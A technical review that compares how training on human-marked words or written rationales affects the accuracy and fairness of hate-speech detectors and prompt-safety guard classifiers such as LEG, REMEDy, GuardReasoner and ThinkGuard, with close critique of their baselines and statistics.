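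Kim and colleagues' model scored higher than label-only BERT on accuracy (70.4% against 69.0%) and on three bias measures: Subgroup (81.5 against 76.2), BPSN (74.8 against 70.9) and BNSP (85.4 against 75.7). However, they took the label-only figures from *HateXplain*, and their model had an extra stage of training. A better control is the BERT they first trained to fill in hidden words from the same posts, without any marks. It reached 70.0% accuracy, 79.0 on Subgroup and 80.9 on BNSP, so about half the gain on those two bias measures came from the extra stage.

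The control scored 67.7 on BPSN, seven points below the model trained on marks. This is the best evidence that training on marks helps a detector avoid flagging harmless mentions of a group, although filling in words lowered BPSN by three points, which explains part of the gap. Kim and colleagues don't report repeated runs. They also compared masking ratios by their test scores, which may favour the 50% ratio they chose.

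### More weight on the marks

If the marks reduce bias, giving them more weight should reduce it further, at least up to a point. Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, varied λ and found the opposite:

| λ | Accuracy | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP | Overlap with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 66.9% | 81.4 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 44.5 |
| 1 | 68.6% | 78.8 | 70.5 | 79.9 | 55.4 |
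| 10 | 68.5% | 76.5 | 70.7 | 78.8 | 55.3 |
| 100 | 68.9% | 76.1 | 71.3 | 79.2 | 56.7 |

They did not train a model with λ at zero, but at 0.001 the marks add only about 0.003 to the loss. With λ at 100, the setting that Mathew and colleagues chose, the Subgroup and BPSN scores are almost the same as those of the original label-only BERT. The improvement in bias scores seen in the first comparison therefore did not recur.

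Mehra and colleagues also hid the names of target groups during training, which should remove the cue directly. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.4%, but the Subgroup score fell from 76.1 to 73.0 and the BPSN score from 71.3 to 70.3. The researchers suggest that without the names, the model may treat phrases such as "get rid of" as toxic even when the sentence is about rubbish.

The best-controlled test is Supervised Rational Attention, which Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. It trains just one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that each compute their own set of attention weights. The loss is

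L = L(label) + α · mean of (aᵢ − rᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is 1 if at least half the workers marked word i and 0 otherwise, and aᵢ is the head's attention to it. The second term applies only to hateful and offensive posts. Because attention weights add up to one, the closest possible match to five marked words gives each of them a fifth.

In Eilertsen and colleagues' main comparison with published models, their method looks less fair than BERT trained on marks in *HateXplain*, with a Subgroup score of 71.4 against 80.7. The marks did not cause this deficit, because their own BERT scored 71.7 without the marks (α = 0). Raising α from 0 to 10 increased accuracy from 68.4% to 69.5%, BPSN from 71.7 to 72.1 and BNSP from 81.7 to 81.9, but lowered Subgroup from 71.7 to 71.2. (The main comparison gives BNSP as 83.5 at the same α, which would be a larger gain.) Even averaged over five random seeds, accuracy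 varied between 67.4% and 70.0% across eleven values of α without a steady trend, so the 1.1-point gain may be chance.

On 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, accuracy was 90.3% without training on the marked words and 90.4% with α set to 10. The Subgroup score fell from 90.1 without that training to 88.2 with α at 10 and 84.6 with α at 100.

### Accuracy and fairness compared

The changes in the English experiments, in points, are:

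| Comparison | Accuracy | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, with and without marks | +0.8 | +3.8 | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| BERT, with and without marks | +0.8 | +4.5 | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| Predicting hidden marks instead of hidden words | +0.4 | +2.5 | +7.1 | +4.5 |
| BERT, λ raised from 0.001 to 100 | +2.0 | −5.3 | −5.1 | +0.2 |
| Supervised Rational Attention, α raised from 0 to 10 | +1.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

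The fairness gains are sometimes larger than the accuracy gains but less consistent. Accuracy rose slightly in every comparison, while Subgroup and BPSN moved in both directions and barely changed in the only experiment with repeated seeds. The usual reading therefore overstates the case for fairness. The consistent accuracy gains are also only modest evidence, because researchers generally choose settings by accuracy or F1. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a counterexample, in which a smaller relative of BERT trained on the marks lost 0.8% in accuracy on HateXplain but gained 0.47% on HatEval, a different set of hateful tweets.

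Differences between baselines that should be equivalent are at least as large as the effects under study. The label-only BERT in *HateXplain* and the one that Eilertsen and colleagues trained differ by 4.5 points on Subgroup, exactly the gain attributed to marks in the first comparison. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, added a separate output layer for the marks to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.6% in a comparison with the same data splits and settings. Elsewhere in the paper, however, label-only RoBERTa has an accuracy of 69.2% on the same task. The 5.6-point difference between the two label-only results is unexplained, and it is seven times the 0.8-point gain. They also measured whether explanations match the marks equally well for each group, but this does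 not show whether the verdicts are biased.

### When people mark different words

Annotators often disagree about which words matter. Mathew and colleagues report that two annotators' marks overlap by 0.54 on average (the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked), compared with 0.36 for words chosen at random. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an overlap of only 0.35 between annotators on the same dataset, so the two research teams probably counted differently.

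Mehra and colleagues tested two ways of settling such disagreements. Using only the words that every worker had marked raised accuracy from 68.9% to 70.0%, while using every word that at least one had marked lowered it to 68.0%. Both rules raised the Subgroup score by more than three points. Since one rule is strict and the other lenient, chance could plausibly explain at least part of that gain.

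Kim and colleagues identify a different problem with attention targets. When a hateful post contains no slurs, the hatred often depends on the whole sentence, so workers mark nearly all of it. The target is then almost uniform, like the target for a normal post.

Muscato and colleagues replaced the words people had marked with random words in Supervised Rational Attention. On HateXplain, which is in English, accuracy was 69.6% with the real marks and 65.9% with random words. On the Portuguese comments, it was 90.4% with either. The English difference may exaggerate the value of real marks, because the random-word figure comes from a single seed, while the 69.6% is identical to the five-seed average that Eilertsen and colleagues published.

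The labels are also uncertain. Predictions from Eilertsen and colleagues' model differed from 597 of the 1,922 test labels. Two researchers reviewed those cases and judged 335 of the labels doubtful. Removing those posts raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, but a rise was almost inevitable because the researchers reviewed only posts the model had apparently got wrong. Still, doubts about 17% of the test labels make a one-point gain in accuracy hard to interpret.

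### Whether attention shows what the model used

Attention that matches human marks is plausible to a reader, but it is faithful only if those words produced the verdict. Mathew and colleagues tested this by removing the five words with the most attention and measuring how far the model's probability for its chosen label fell. For BERT, the drop was 0.447 without training on marks and 0.424 with it, so the training did not make attention a better guide to which words drove the verdict. They also ranked words with LIME, which estimates each word's influence by removing words and recording how the output changes. In the BERT trained on marks, removing LIME's top five words lowered the probability by 0.500, so attention had missed some of the words that mattered most.

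In Supervised Rational Attention, raising α from 0 to 10 increased the overlap between attention and the words people marked from 12 to 65, while accuracy and bias hardly changed. Results were similar for every head Eilertsen and colleagues tried in the same layer. A head can evidently learn to reproduce human marks without much effect on the model's judgments.

One example is a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur. The trained head put 99% of its attention on the slur, and the model correctly labelled the post as normal. The attention weights show that the head focused on the slur, but they don't show why the model judged the post harmless.

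## A prompt classifier that also labels the harmful words

Most guard datasets give a verdict for each prompt but don't mark the words that make it unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, had a language model mark those words, then trained a small guard called LEG to predict both the marks and the verdict. On prompts like those it was trained on, LEG is mostly no better than a model that predicts only the verdict. On other datasets its verdicts are usually better, sometimes by a wide margin, but training on the marks accounts for only part of that improvement.

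### One encoder with two heads

LEG is built on DeBERTa-v3, a newer variant of BERT, and comes in extra-small (22 million parameters), base (86 million) and large (304 million) sizes. Its two heads, each a single linear layer, share an encoder. The word head labels each token safe or unsafe, while the prompt head classifies the whole prompt from a weighted average of the token vectors. Neither head receives the other's output, so training on word labels can affect the prompt's classification only by changing the shared encoder.

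Islam and Surdeanu trained a separate LEG on each of three datasets and tested each one on all three. AEGIS2.0 includes many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. WildGuardMix combines adversarial prompts with ordinary ones. ToxicChat consists of real users' prompts, of which fewer than 7% are unsafe.

### Word labels from two opposed questions

A language model that is asked why a prompt is unsafe tends to give reasons even if the prompt is harmless. Islam and Surdeanu use this tendency as a filter. They ask GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, why a prompt is considered safe and, separately, why it is considered unsafe. Each time, the model returns its own verdict and a list of words. The researchers keep the words only if both verdicts match the dataset's label, so the model has to reject the premise of one question.

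They then keep only the words that appear in both lists. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", one list had "hack into" and "steal personal data", and the other had "hack", "steal personal data" and "account", so "hack" and "steal personal data" were labelled unsafe and all the other words safe.

The filter left word labels for about two-thirds of the prompts in AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix and 86% of those in ToxicChat. The remaining prompts train only the prompt head. They probably include many of the hardest ones, since GPT-4o-mini twice failed to agree with the dataset on them. The word labels may therefore be missing where they would help most.

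One human expert marked the harmful words in 50 prompts from each test set. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.54 on AEGIS2.0, 0.55 on WildGuardMix and 0.44 on ToxicChat. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ended, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had less success in *From Judgment to Interference* when they asked a capable language model to find harmful words in chatbot replies. They judged the results unreliable and instead marked every noun, verb and adjective in sentences that a language model had labelled harmful. They did not try opposed questions, which might have helped.

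Islam and Surdeanu compared their method with a jury of three open models, which labeled a word only when all three marked it. The base LEG had a word F1 of 60.3 against the expert's marks on AEGIS2.0 when trained on labels from the opposed questions, and 50.0 when trained on the jury's labels. But the jury also used different models, so the questions may not explain the difference. LR-GUARD, a later guard described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), reuses the word labels from the opposed questions.

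### Learned task weights

LEG's training loss is

L = L(verdict) / 2σ₁² + L(words) / 2σ₂² + ln σ₁ + ln σ₂.

Training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂ along with the rest of the model. Increasing σ₂ reduces the weight of the word labels, while the term ln σ₂ stops σ₂ from growing without limit. Kendall and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 to give noisy tasks less weight. However, *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) notes that σ also reflects the model's capacity and how much data it has been trained on.

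For fixed losses, the total is smallest when each σ² equals its task's loss. A verdict loss of 0.4 would then get a weight of 1.25, and a word loss of 0.05 would get a weight of 10, so each weighted loss would be 0.5. A 10% reduction in either loss would lower the total by the same amount. The word loss is likely to be small, and so could get a large weight, because it is averaged over all the tokens in a prompt and most of them are easy to recognize as safe.

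In practice the weights may hardly have moved. Islam and Surdeanu trained with the AdamW optimizer, which usually changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. They give a single learning rate of 0.00002. If that rate also applied to σ, 5,000 steps would move σ by only about 0.1.

Evidence that learned weights help is mixed. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Kendall and colleagues' models outperformed identical ones with the best fixed weights. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues, 2024) found that a refined version of Kendall's method only matched an exhaustive search over fixed weights, and that the choice of weighting method mattered less in larger networks.

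### Extra weight for words used in the typical way

Islam and Surdeanu also add what they call weak supervision, which uses word counts from the training data to give some mistakes more weight. Each token gets a score,

δ = |safe uses − unsafe uses| / (safe uses + unsafe uses),

but only if its label in the current prompt matches its more common use. Otherwise δ is zero. The token's ordinary loss is then multiplied by 1 + δ(1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and γ is a constant. The factor (1 − p)^γ comes from focal loss, a method that concentrates training on examples the model gets wrong. A similar score for the whole prompt adjusts the verdict loss.

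Suppose "kill" has been labeled unsafe 90 times and safe 10 times, which makes δ 0.8. In "How to kill someone?", the word has its usual label, unsafe. If the model gives that label a probability of only 0.2 and γ is 2, the loss is multiplied by 1.51. In "How to kill a computer process?", the word is labeled safe, so δ is zero and the loss is unchanged.

Islam and Surdeanu set δ to zero when the counts are misleading, so that they can't distort training. But a mistake on the prompt about killing a computer process now counts only two-thirds as much as an equally bad mistake on the murder prompt, because the murder prompt's weight has gone up. This could make the model rely more on "kill" as a spurious cue, since the exceptions that would teach it to use context have less influence.

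### Verdicts with and without the word head

The label-only baseline is the same DeBERTa model trained only on verdicts. The table shows F1 on the unsafe class, as means and standard deviations over three random seeds. There is no baseline for the extra-small model.

| Trained on → tested on | Base, label-only | Base, LEG | Change | Large, label-only | Large, LEG | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
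| AEGIS2.0 → AEGIS2.0 | 87.37 ± 0.40 | 86.56 ± 0.11 | −0.81 | 87.37 ± 0.07 | 87.54 ± 0.18 | +0.17 |
| AEGIS2.0 → WildGuardMix | 74.96 ± 1.11 | 75.56 ± 0.70 | +0.60 | 76.71 ± 0.42 | 79.04 ± 0.40 | +2.33 |
| AEGIS2.0 → ToxicChat | 57.14 ± 1.21 | 67.59 ± 0.56 | +10.45 | 61.24 ± 2.08 | 69.98 ± 1.47 | +8.74 |
| WildGuardMix → AEGIS2.0 | 81.11 ± 0.40 | 82.07 ± 1.28 | +0.96 | 81.45 ± 0.23 | 81.59 ± 0.04 | +0.14 |
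| WildGuardMix → WildGuardMix | 87.23 ± 0.26 | 86.87 ± 0.26 | −0.36 | 87.08 ± 0.39 | 87.74 ± 0.44 | +0.66 |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | 57.86 ± 0.83 | 55.30 ± 1.49 | −2.56 | 59.30 ± 3.16 | 61.67 ± 3.14 | +2.37 |
| ToxicChat → AEGIS2.0 | 72.78 ± 2.44 | 78.55 ± 0.44 | +5.77 | 75.83 ± 1.30 | 78.03 ± 1.58 | +2.20 |
| ToxicChat → WildGuardMix | 65.08 ± 2.13 | 66.70 ± 1.31 | +1.62 | 66.30 ± 2.51 | 67.52 ± 3.72 | +1.22 |
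| ToxicChat → ToxicChat | 76.57 ± 0.97 | 68.67 ± 1.97 | −7.90 | 74.51 ± 1.21 | 78.58 ± 1.24 | +4.07 |

When the training and test data come from the same dataset, four of the six changes are smaller than one point. The other two are on ToxicChat, where the base model has a large loss and the large model has a gain. When the data come from different datasets, LEG has the higher mean in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the average gain is 2.8 points. However, seven of those 12 changes are less than twice their standard error, and more than half of the total gain comes from the two models trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on ToxicChat.

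The base model scores lower than the label-only model on ToxicChat largely because of where its threshold is set. In one run it caught 89.5% of unsafe prompts, but only 54% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. If 70 of 1,000 prompts were unsafe, it would correctly flag about 63 and raise about 53 false alarms. Choosing a better threshold on development data raised F1 from 67 to 75. That is still below the label-only model's 76.57, which Islam and Surdeanu obtained without adjusting its threshold.

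The gains on ToxicChat could have a similar cause. Suppose the large model trained on AEGIS2.0 catches 56 of the 70 unsafe prompts, with or without the word head. Its F1 would rise from 61 to 70 if it wrongly flagged 34 safe prompts instead of 57, which would lower the false-positive rate from 6.1% to 3.7%. A modest shift in the scores could produce the same change without making the model better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones. Recall at 1% false positives would help show whether the ranking improved, but Islam and Surdeanu report only F1 in this comparison.

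The researchers tested LEG's use of context with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process?" The word head helped the large models on this test. The large model trained on WildGuardMix flagged 6.4% of the harmless prompts without the word head and 1.6% with it, or 16 and 4 prompts if the set has its usual 250 harmless ones. Its F1 rose from 88.1 to 92.9, so it didn't simply flag fewer prompts of every kind. The other two large models also made fewer false alarms and had a higher F1 with the word head. Among the base models, only the one trained on ToxicChat improved. The false-positive rate stayed at 5.6% for the one trained on WildGuardMix and rose from 38.8% to 40.0% for the one trained on AEGIS2.0.

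### How much comes from the word labels

LEG differs from its label-only baseline in both the word labels and the weak supervision. Islam and Surdeanu also trained a version that uses ordinary losses but keeps the word labels and the learned task weights. The difference between this version's score and the baseline's estimates what the word labels add. The difference between the full LEG's score and this version's gives the effect of the weak supervision.

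| Trained on → tested on | Base, word labels | Base, weak supervision | Large, word labels | Large, weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 → AEGIS2.0 | −0.92 | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| AEGIS2.0 → WildGuardMix | −0.16 | −0.04 | +2.89 | −0.92 |
| AEGIS2.0 → ToxicChat | +10.53 | +0.49 | +7.20 | +2.74 |
| WildGuardMix → AEGIS2.0 | −0.37 | +2.81 | −0.31 | +0.42 |
| WildGuardMix → WildGuardMix | −0.80 | +0.66 | +1.40 | −0.51 |
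| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | −1.38 | −0.75 | +0.32 | +3.93 |
| ToxicChat → AEGIS2.0 | +5.64 | +0.57 | −2.00 | +2.55 |
| ToxicChat → WildGuardMix | +0.84 | +2.29 | −2.85 | +0.36 |
| ToxicChat → ToxicChat | −5.88 | −3.26 | +3.91 | +1.34 |

With ordinary losses, the word labels improved only six of the 12 out-of-domain verdict scores. The average gain was 1.7 points, or 0.3 without the two AEGIS2.0-to-ToxicChat results. Those two gains are large with or without the weak supervision, so the weak supervision cannot be their main cause. In the other results, much of LEG's out-of-domain advantage seems to come from the altered loss, although the ablation scores appear to be single runs. For instance, the full base LEG trained on WildGuardMix scored 83.55 on AEGIS2.0 in the ablation but averaged 82.07 over three seeds.

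Another test varied how many prompts had word labels. When the share on WildGuardMix rose from 20% to the full two-thirds, the base model's word F1 improved from 71.8 to 73.3, but its verdict F1 hardly changed, from 86.2 to 86.4. On ToxicChat, labeling 20% of prompts was enough to cause most of the drop in verdict F1, which fell to 68.2. If the content of the labels drove the verdict, adding more of them would probably have changed verdict F1 more clearly, though the first 20% might already supply most of what the encoder can use.

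LEG has no comparison with random word labels, which would be a better control because random marks alone helped in Pruthi and colleagues' film-review experiments. LEG's word labels also reflect GPT-4o-mini's judgments about which phrases are dangerous, and those judgments may generalize across datasets better than one dataset's verdicts do.

### Transfer from verdicts to word labels

Training on both tasks together improves the word labels much more than the verdicts. Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG with a model trained only to label words. Within the same dataset, LEG's word F1 was higher in all six comparisons, by 5.5 to 22.0 points. Word F1 rose from 69.5 to 79.6 for the large model trained on AEGIS2.0, and from 45.5 to 66.0 for the one trained on ToxicChat.

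LEG outperformed the word-only model in 10 of 12 out-of-domain comparisons. In the other two, the models were trained on ToxicChat and tested on WildGuardMix, and LEG had the lower word F1, at 33.8 versus 46.3 for the base model and 38.1 versus 47.9 for the large one. These two results contradict Islam and Surdeanu's statement that LEG consistently outperforms the word-only model.

*Seeing Both the Forest and the Trees* (2020) describes an earlier model that labels both sentences and words. It attributes this kind of transfer to attention, because learning which words to attend to for the sentence label also helps the model label the words. That model uses the same attention scores for both, whereas LEG's heads share only the encoder. LEG may also benefit from extra data, because it learns from the verdicts on prompts that have no word labels.

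### What masking words can show

To test whether the marked words are faithful, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that LEG was most confident were unsafe and asked it for a new verdict. These are the F1 scores of the large models, each tested on the dataset it was trained on:

| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Two words masked | Three words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.75 | 66.11 | 50.31 | 37.80 |
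| WildGuardMix | 87.97 | 83.91 | 80.15 | 77.68 |
| ToxicChat | 79.76 | 70.94 | 63.23 | 56.84 |

Removing the marked words changes many of the prompt head's verdicts, and Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the head relies on those words and that the explanations are therefore faithful. But masking "burn" in "I'll burn his car" also removes much of the threat, and a good guard might reasonably classify the rest as safe even if it had never been trained to mark words. That verdict would count as an error in the F1 score because the prompt keeps its original label.

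A fair test would compare this drop with the effect of masking random words, a requirement that *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) traces to Samek and colleagues. That paper also warns that text with missing words is unlike the text a model was trained on, which can change the model's output regardless of what the missing words mean. Islam and Surdeanu don't mask random words, and they don't mask LEG's chosen words in prompts for the label-only model. If the label-only model's F1 fell just as far, the drop would show that those words matter to any guard, not that LEG's two heads are specially linked.

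Researchers usually measure two things when they delete words. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) defines comprehensiveness as the fall in predicted probability when the important words are removed, and sufficiency as the fall when only those words are kept. LEG's test resembles the first, with F1 in place of probability, but does not check whether the marked words are enough to produce the verdict. On WildGuardMix, F1 was still 77.7 after the three most suspicious words were removed, so most of the verdicts there must depend partly on something other than those words.

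### Marking harmless phrases as well

In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) train one encoder to judge safety and mark spans of text, but the spans are personal data such as names and addresses. Of their 467,273 training examples, 108,702 have marked spans. They suggest that the two tasks share useful features and don't compete for capacity, but they don't report how well a model trained without the spans judges safety, so their results can't show whether learning to mark spans helps or hurts the safety judgments.

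*REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison. Its dataset has 6,011 prompts, in which annotators marked harmful acts, the targets of those acts, and phrases that look harmful but aren't. For example, they marked "kill the lights" as harmless in "How do I kill the lights?" Prompts like this are labelled "doubtful", unsafe prompts "malicious", and plainly safe ones "benign". The researchers fine-tuned three text-generating models in three ways: on verdicts alone, on verdicts plus the marks for harmful acts and targets, and on verdicts plus all the marks.

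The table shows F1 × 100, except for OR-Bench-hard, which contains only harmless prompts that look unsafe and so gives accuracy.

| Model | Training | REMEDy | AEGIS | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Label-only | 95 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 68 |
| | No harmless marks | 95 | 83 | 75 | 80 | 73 |
| | All marks | 96 | 82 | 72 | 81 | 83 |
| Mistral, 7B | Label-only | 96 | 87 | 74 | 86 | 66 |
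| | No harmless marks | 96 | 82 | 77 | 84 | 69 |
| | All marks | 97 | 86 | 74 | 84 | 70 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | Label-only | 96 | 88 | 72 | 86 | 68 |
| | No harmless marks | 97 | 87 | 73 | 87 | 64 |
| | All marks | 98 | 87 | 76 | 84 | 82 |

Adding all the marks raised accuracy on OR-Bench-hard by 15 points for Llama, 4 for Mistral and 14 for Gemma. On WildGuardMix, the only out-of-domain dataset here, F1 fell by two points for every model. Part of the gain on OR-Bench-hard may therefore come from the models flagging fewer prompts of every kind. Marking harmful phrases and targets but not harmless ones had mixed effects, including a four-point loss for Gemma on OR-Bench-hard.

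Piano and colleagues credit the harmless marks with reducing false alarms. These marks train the model directly on exceptions such as "kill the lights", whereas LEG's weak supervision gives exceptions less influence. But the label-only models learned only two verdicts, benign and malicious, while the full training adds a third, "doubtful". That extra category might have taught the models much of the same thing without any marked phrases.

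The size of Gemma's gain is also uncertain. With all marks, its accuracy on OR-Bench-hard is 82% in this comparison but 75% in the main results. Using the lower figure would halve the improvement over label-only training.

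## Guard models trained to reason first, compared with the same models trained on labels alone

GuardReasoner writes a full rationale before giving its verdict, whereas LEG marks words alongside its verdict. GuardReasoner's developers credit the rationales with gains of 6 to 16 points of F1. Na then trained models on the same corpus with and without the rationales, and the gain disappeared. The two studies report mostly similar performance for rationale-first models but different performance for label-only models.

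### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined four public datasets. About two-thirds of the examples come from WildGuardTrain. The guard decides whether a prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each prompt and reply with the correct labels, and asked for the reasoning steps that lead to those labels. They count 127,544 examples, while Na counts 127,465 in the public version. The rationales contain about 460,000 steps, or 3.6 per example.

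Training has two stages. In the first, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters learn to write the rationale and then the labels. The second stage concentrates on hard cases. The first-stage model answers each training example several times with random sampling, and an example counts as hard if some answers are right and others wrong. Liu and colleagues pair a right answer with a wrong one and train the model to prefer the right one, using a method called direct preference optimization. The loss for a pair is

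L = −α ln σ(β [ln(P(right) / P₀(right)) − ln(P(wrong) / P₀(wrong))]),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer, including its rationale, and P₀ is the probability that the first-stage model gave it. The logistic function σ turns the bracket into a number between 0 and 1, and β is 0.01. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is higher when more of the sampled answers were wrong. An answer counts as right if its labels are right, so a poor rationale that happens to end in the correct labels also gets rewarded.

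Liu and colleagues calculate the overall score from 13 test sets, weighting them by size within each task and then averaging the three tasks, so detecting refusals makes up a third of the score. The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner scored 84.1, compared with 63.3 for Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model, and 78.6 for GPT-4o when prompted to reason. GuardReasoner scored only 2.1 points higher than WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard that gives labels without a rationale.

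### GuardReasoner's label-only baselines

These comparisons mix the effect of rationales with differences in training data. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the same Llama models on labels alone, once on WildGuardTrain and once on all four datasets. The table gives F1 for those models and for the rationale-first models after their first stage of training.

| Size | Task | Labels, WildGuardTrain | Labels, four datasets | Rationales, four datasets |
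|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Harmful prompts | 63.0 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| | Harmful replies | 72.1 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| | Refusals | 88.0 | 68.1 | 86.0 |
| 3B | Harmful prompts | 58.4 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
| | Harmful replies | 74.2 | 66.8 | 79.3 |
| | Refusals | 88.2 | 73.4 | 86.5 |
| 8B | Harmful prompts | 74.3 | 66.1 | 80.4 |
| | Harmful replies | 74.7 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| | Refusals | 87.7 | 56.6 | 89.6 |

With all four datasets, rationales raised the average by 6.3 points in the smallest model, 9.2 in the middle one and 15.9 in the largest. (Liu and colleagues report an average of 74.7 for the smallest label-only model, but its task scores average 72.3, which would make the first gain 8.7.) The gain at 8 billion parameters is so large because the label-only model did badly, averaging 67.5, less than the label-only model an eighth of its size. The rising gains therefore may not mean that larger models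 benefit more from reasoning.

Most of that shortfall is in refusals. Adding three datasets to WildGuardTrain lowered the largest model's F1 on refusals from 87.7 to 56.6. More labelled data doesn't normally lower F1 this way, and the cause is probably that the added datasets have no refusal labels or record them differently. Liu and colleagues don't investigate the drop and describe the two label-only baselines as comparable. Where the label-only model's score did not fall sharply, rationales added only 0.5 and 0.3 points on harmful replies in the smallest and largest models, and 2.0 on harmful prompts in the middle one.

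The preference stage added another 0.7 to 1.0 points to the average. Liu and colleagues could have trained a label-only model to prefer right labels over wrong ones on the same hard examples, but did not, so part of this gain may come from extra practice on hard cases.

### ThinkGuard's critiques

Wen and colleagues compared ThinkGuard with a more reliable label-only baseline. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on up to 15,000 examples from BeaverTails, a set of labelled prompts and replies. One version learned only the labels, and the other learned to give the labels and then a critique. Because the critique comes after the labels, any difference between the two versions' verdicts comes from training.

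| Test set | F1, label-only | F1, with critiques | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 | −1.4 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 | +7.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 | −0.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 | +4.9 |

Critiques slightly lowered F1 on the dataset the models were trained on and raised it on two of the three others, much as word labels did for LEG. A shift in threshold might explain LEG's gain on ToxicChat, but it is less likely to explain the gains here, because Wen and colleagues also found a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a guard ranks unsafe items across all thresholds. That area rose from 59.1 to 65.3 on ToxicChat and from 76.2 to 80.5 on WildGuardMix.

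This is the best evidence so far that training on rationales can improve verdicts on unfamiliar data, though Wen and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their scoring also requires a guard to name the right harm category for unsafe items, so some of the gain may come from more accurate categories rather than better safe-or-unsafe decisions.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version that writes its explanation before its label. On BeaverTails, with 15,000 training examples, it did worse than the label-only model on all three of their measures. One of these, macro F1, averages F1 scores over the harm categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

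| Training target | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Label, then explanation | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |
| Explanation, then label | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |

With 9,000 examples, the order mattered less, and the explanation-first version had the higher F1 (71.0 against 69.9). Wen and colleagues compare the two orders only on BeaverTails, so it's unclear whether an explanation-first guard would keep the gains on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix.

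### GuardReasoner's corpus without the rationales

Na trained each model for one pass over the GuardReasoner corpus, with three random seeds. The scores use GuardReasoner's average over three tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Rationale-first | Label-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

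Llama-3.2-1B is also the smallest base model in GuardReasoner, so the two studies are easy to compare. The rationale-first models have nearly the same score, 81.35 for Na and 81.01 for Liu and colleagues after the first stage. The label-only models differ by 6.7 points, with 81.42 for Na and 74.71 for Liu and colleagues. Na took the labels from the finished corpus, where every example has them in the same three-part form, which would have avoided the suspected problem with refusals. The large gain in GuardReasoner's ablation therefore probably reflects a weak label-only baseline.

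Na's result doesn't rule out a small gain. Na reports that the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.4 points. If it was 0.4, a 95% interval for the effect of rationales runs from about −1.0 to +0.8 points. An operator might not want a gain that small anyway, because Liu and colleagues found that the largest GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for its label-only counterpart.

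The released GuardReasoner-1B scored 82.05 when Na tested it, 0.63 points above Na's label-only Llama. But GuardReasoner-1B had the preference stage and three passes over the data, while the label-only model had one pass. In Na's experiments with ModernBERT, a longer training schedule alone raised the score from 82.90 to 83.37, so extra training could account for most of the 0.63 points.

Na did not ask the rationale-trained Llama for an immediate verdict, so training on rationales could have helped the model while writing them before giving a verdict hurt it, and the two effects could have cancelled out. That would fit ThinkGuard's results, where the model did better when it explained its verdict afterward than when it wrote the explanation first.

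T5-base lost seven points with rationales. Na attributes this to exposure bias, which arises because each new token follows correct text in training but follows the model's own output in use. BART-base, a model of similar size, lost even more accuracy when Ludan and colleagues had it explain first. Na treats the T5 result as supporting evidence and bases the main claim on the Llama results.

ModernBERT reads the whole text in both directions and labels it in a single pass. It did at least as well as GuardReasoner-1B on 9 of the 13 test sets. Because ModernBERT has a different architecture and newer pretraining, Na does not attribute its higher score to training without rationales, and concludes only that a small label-only model can match a reasoning guard.

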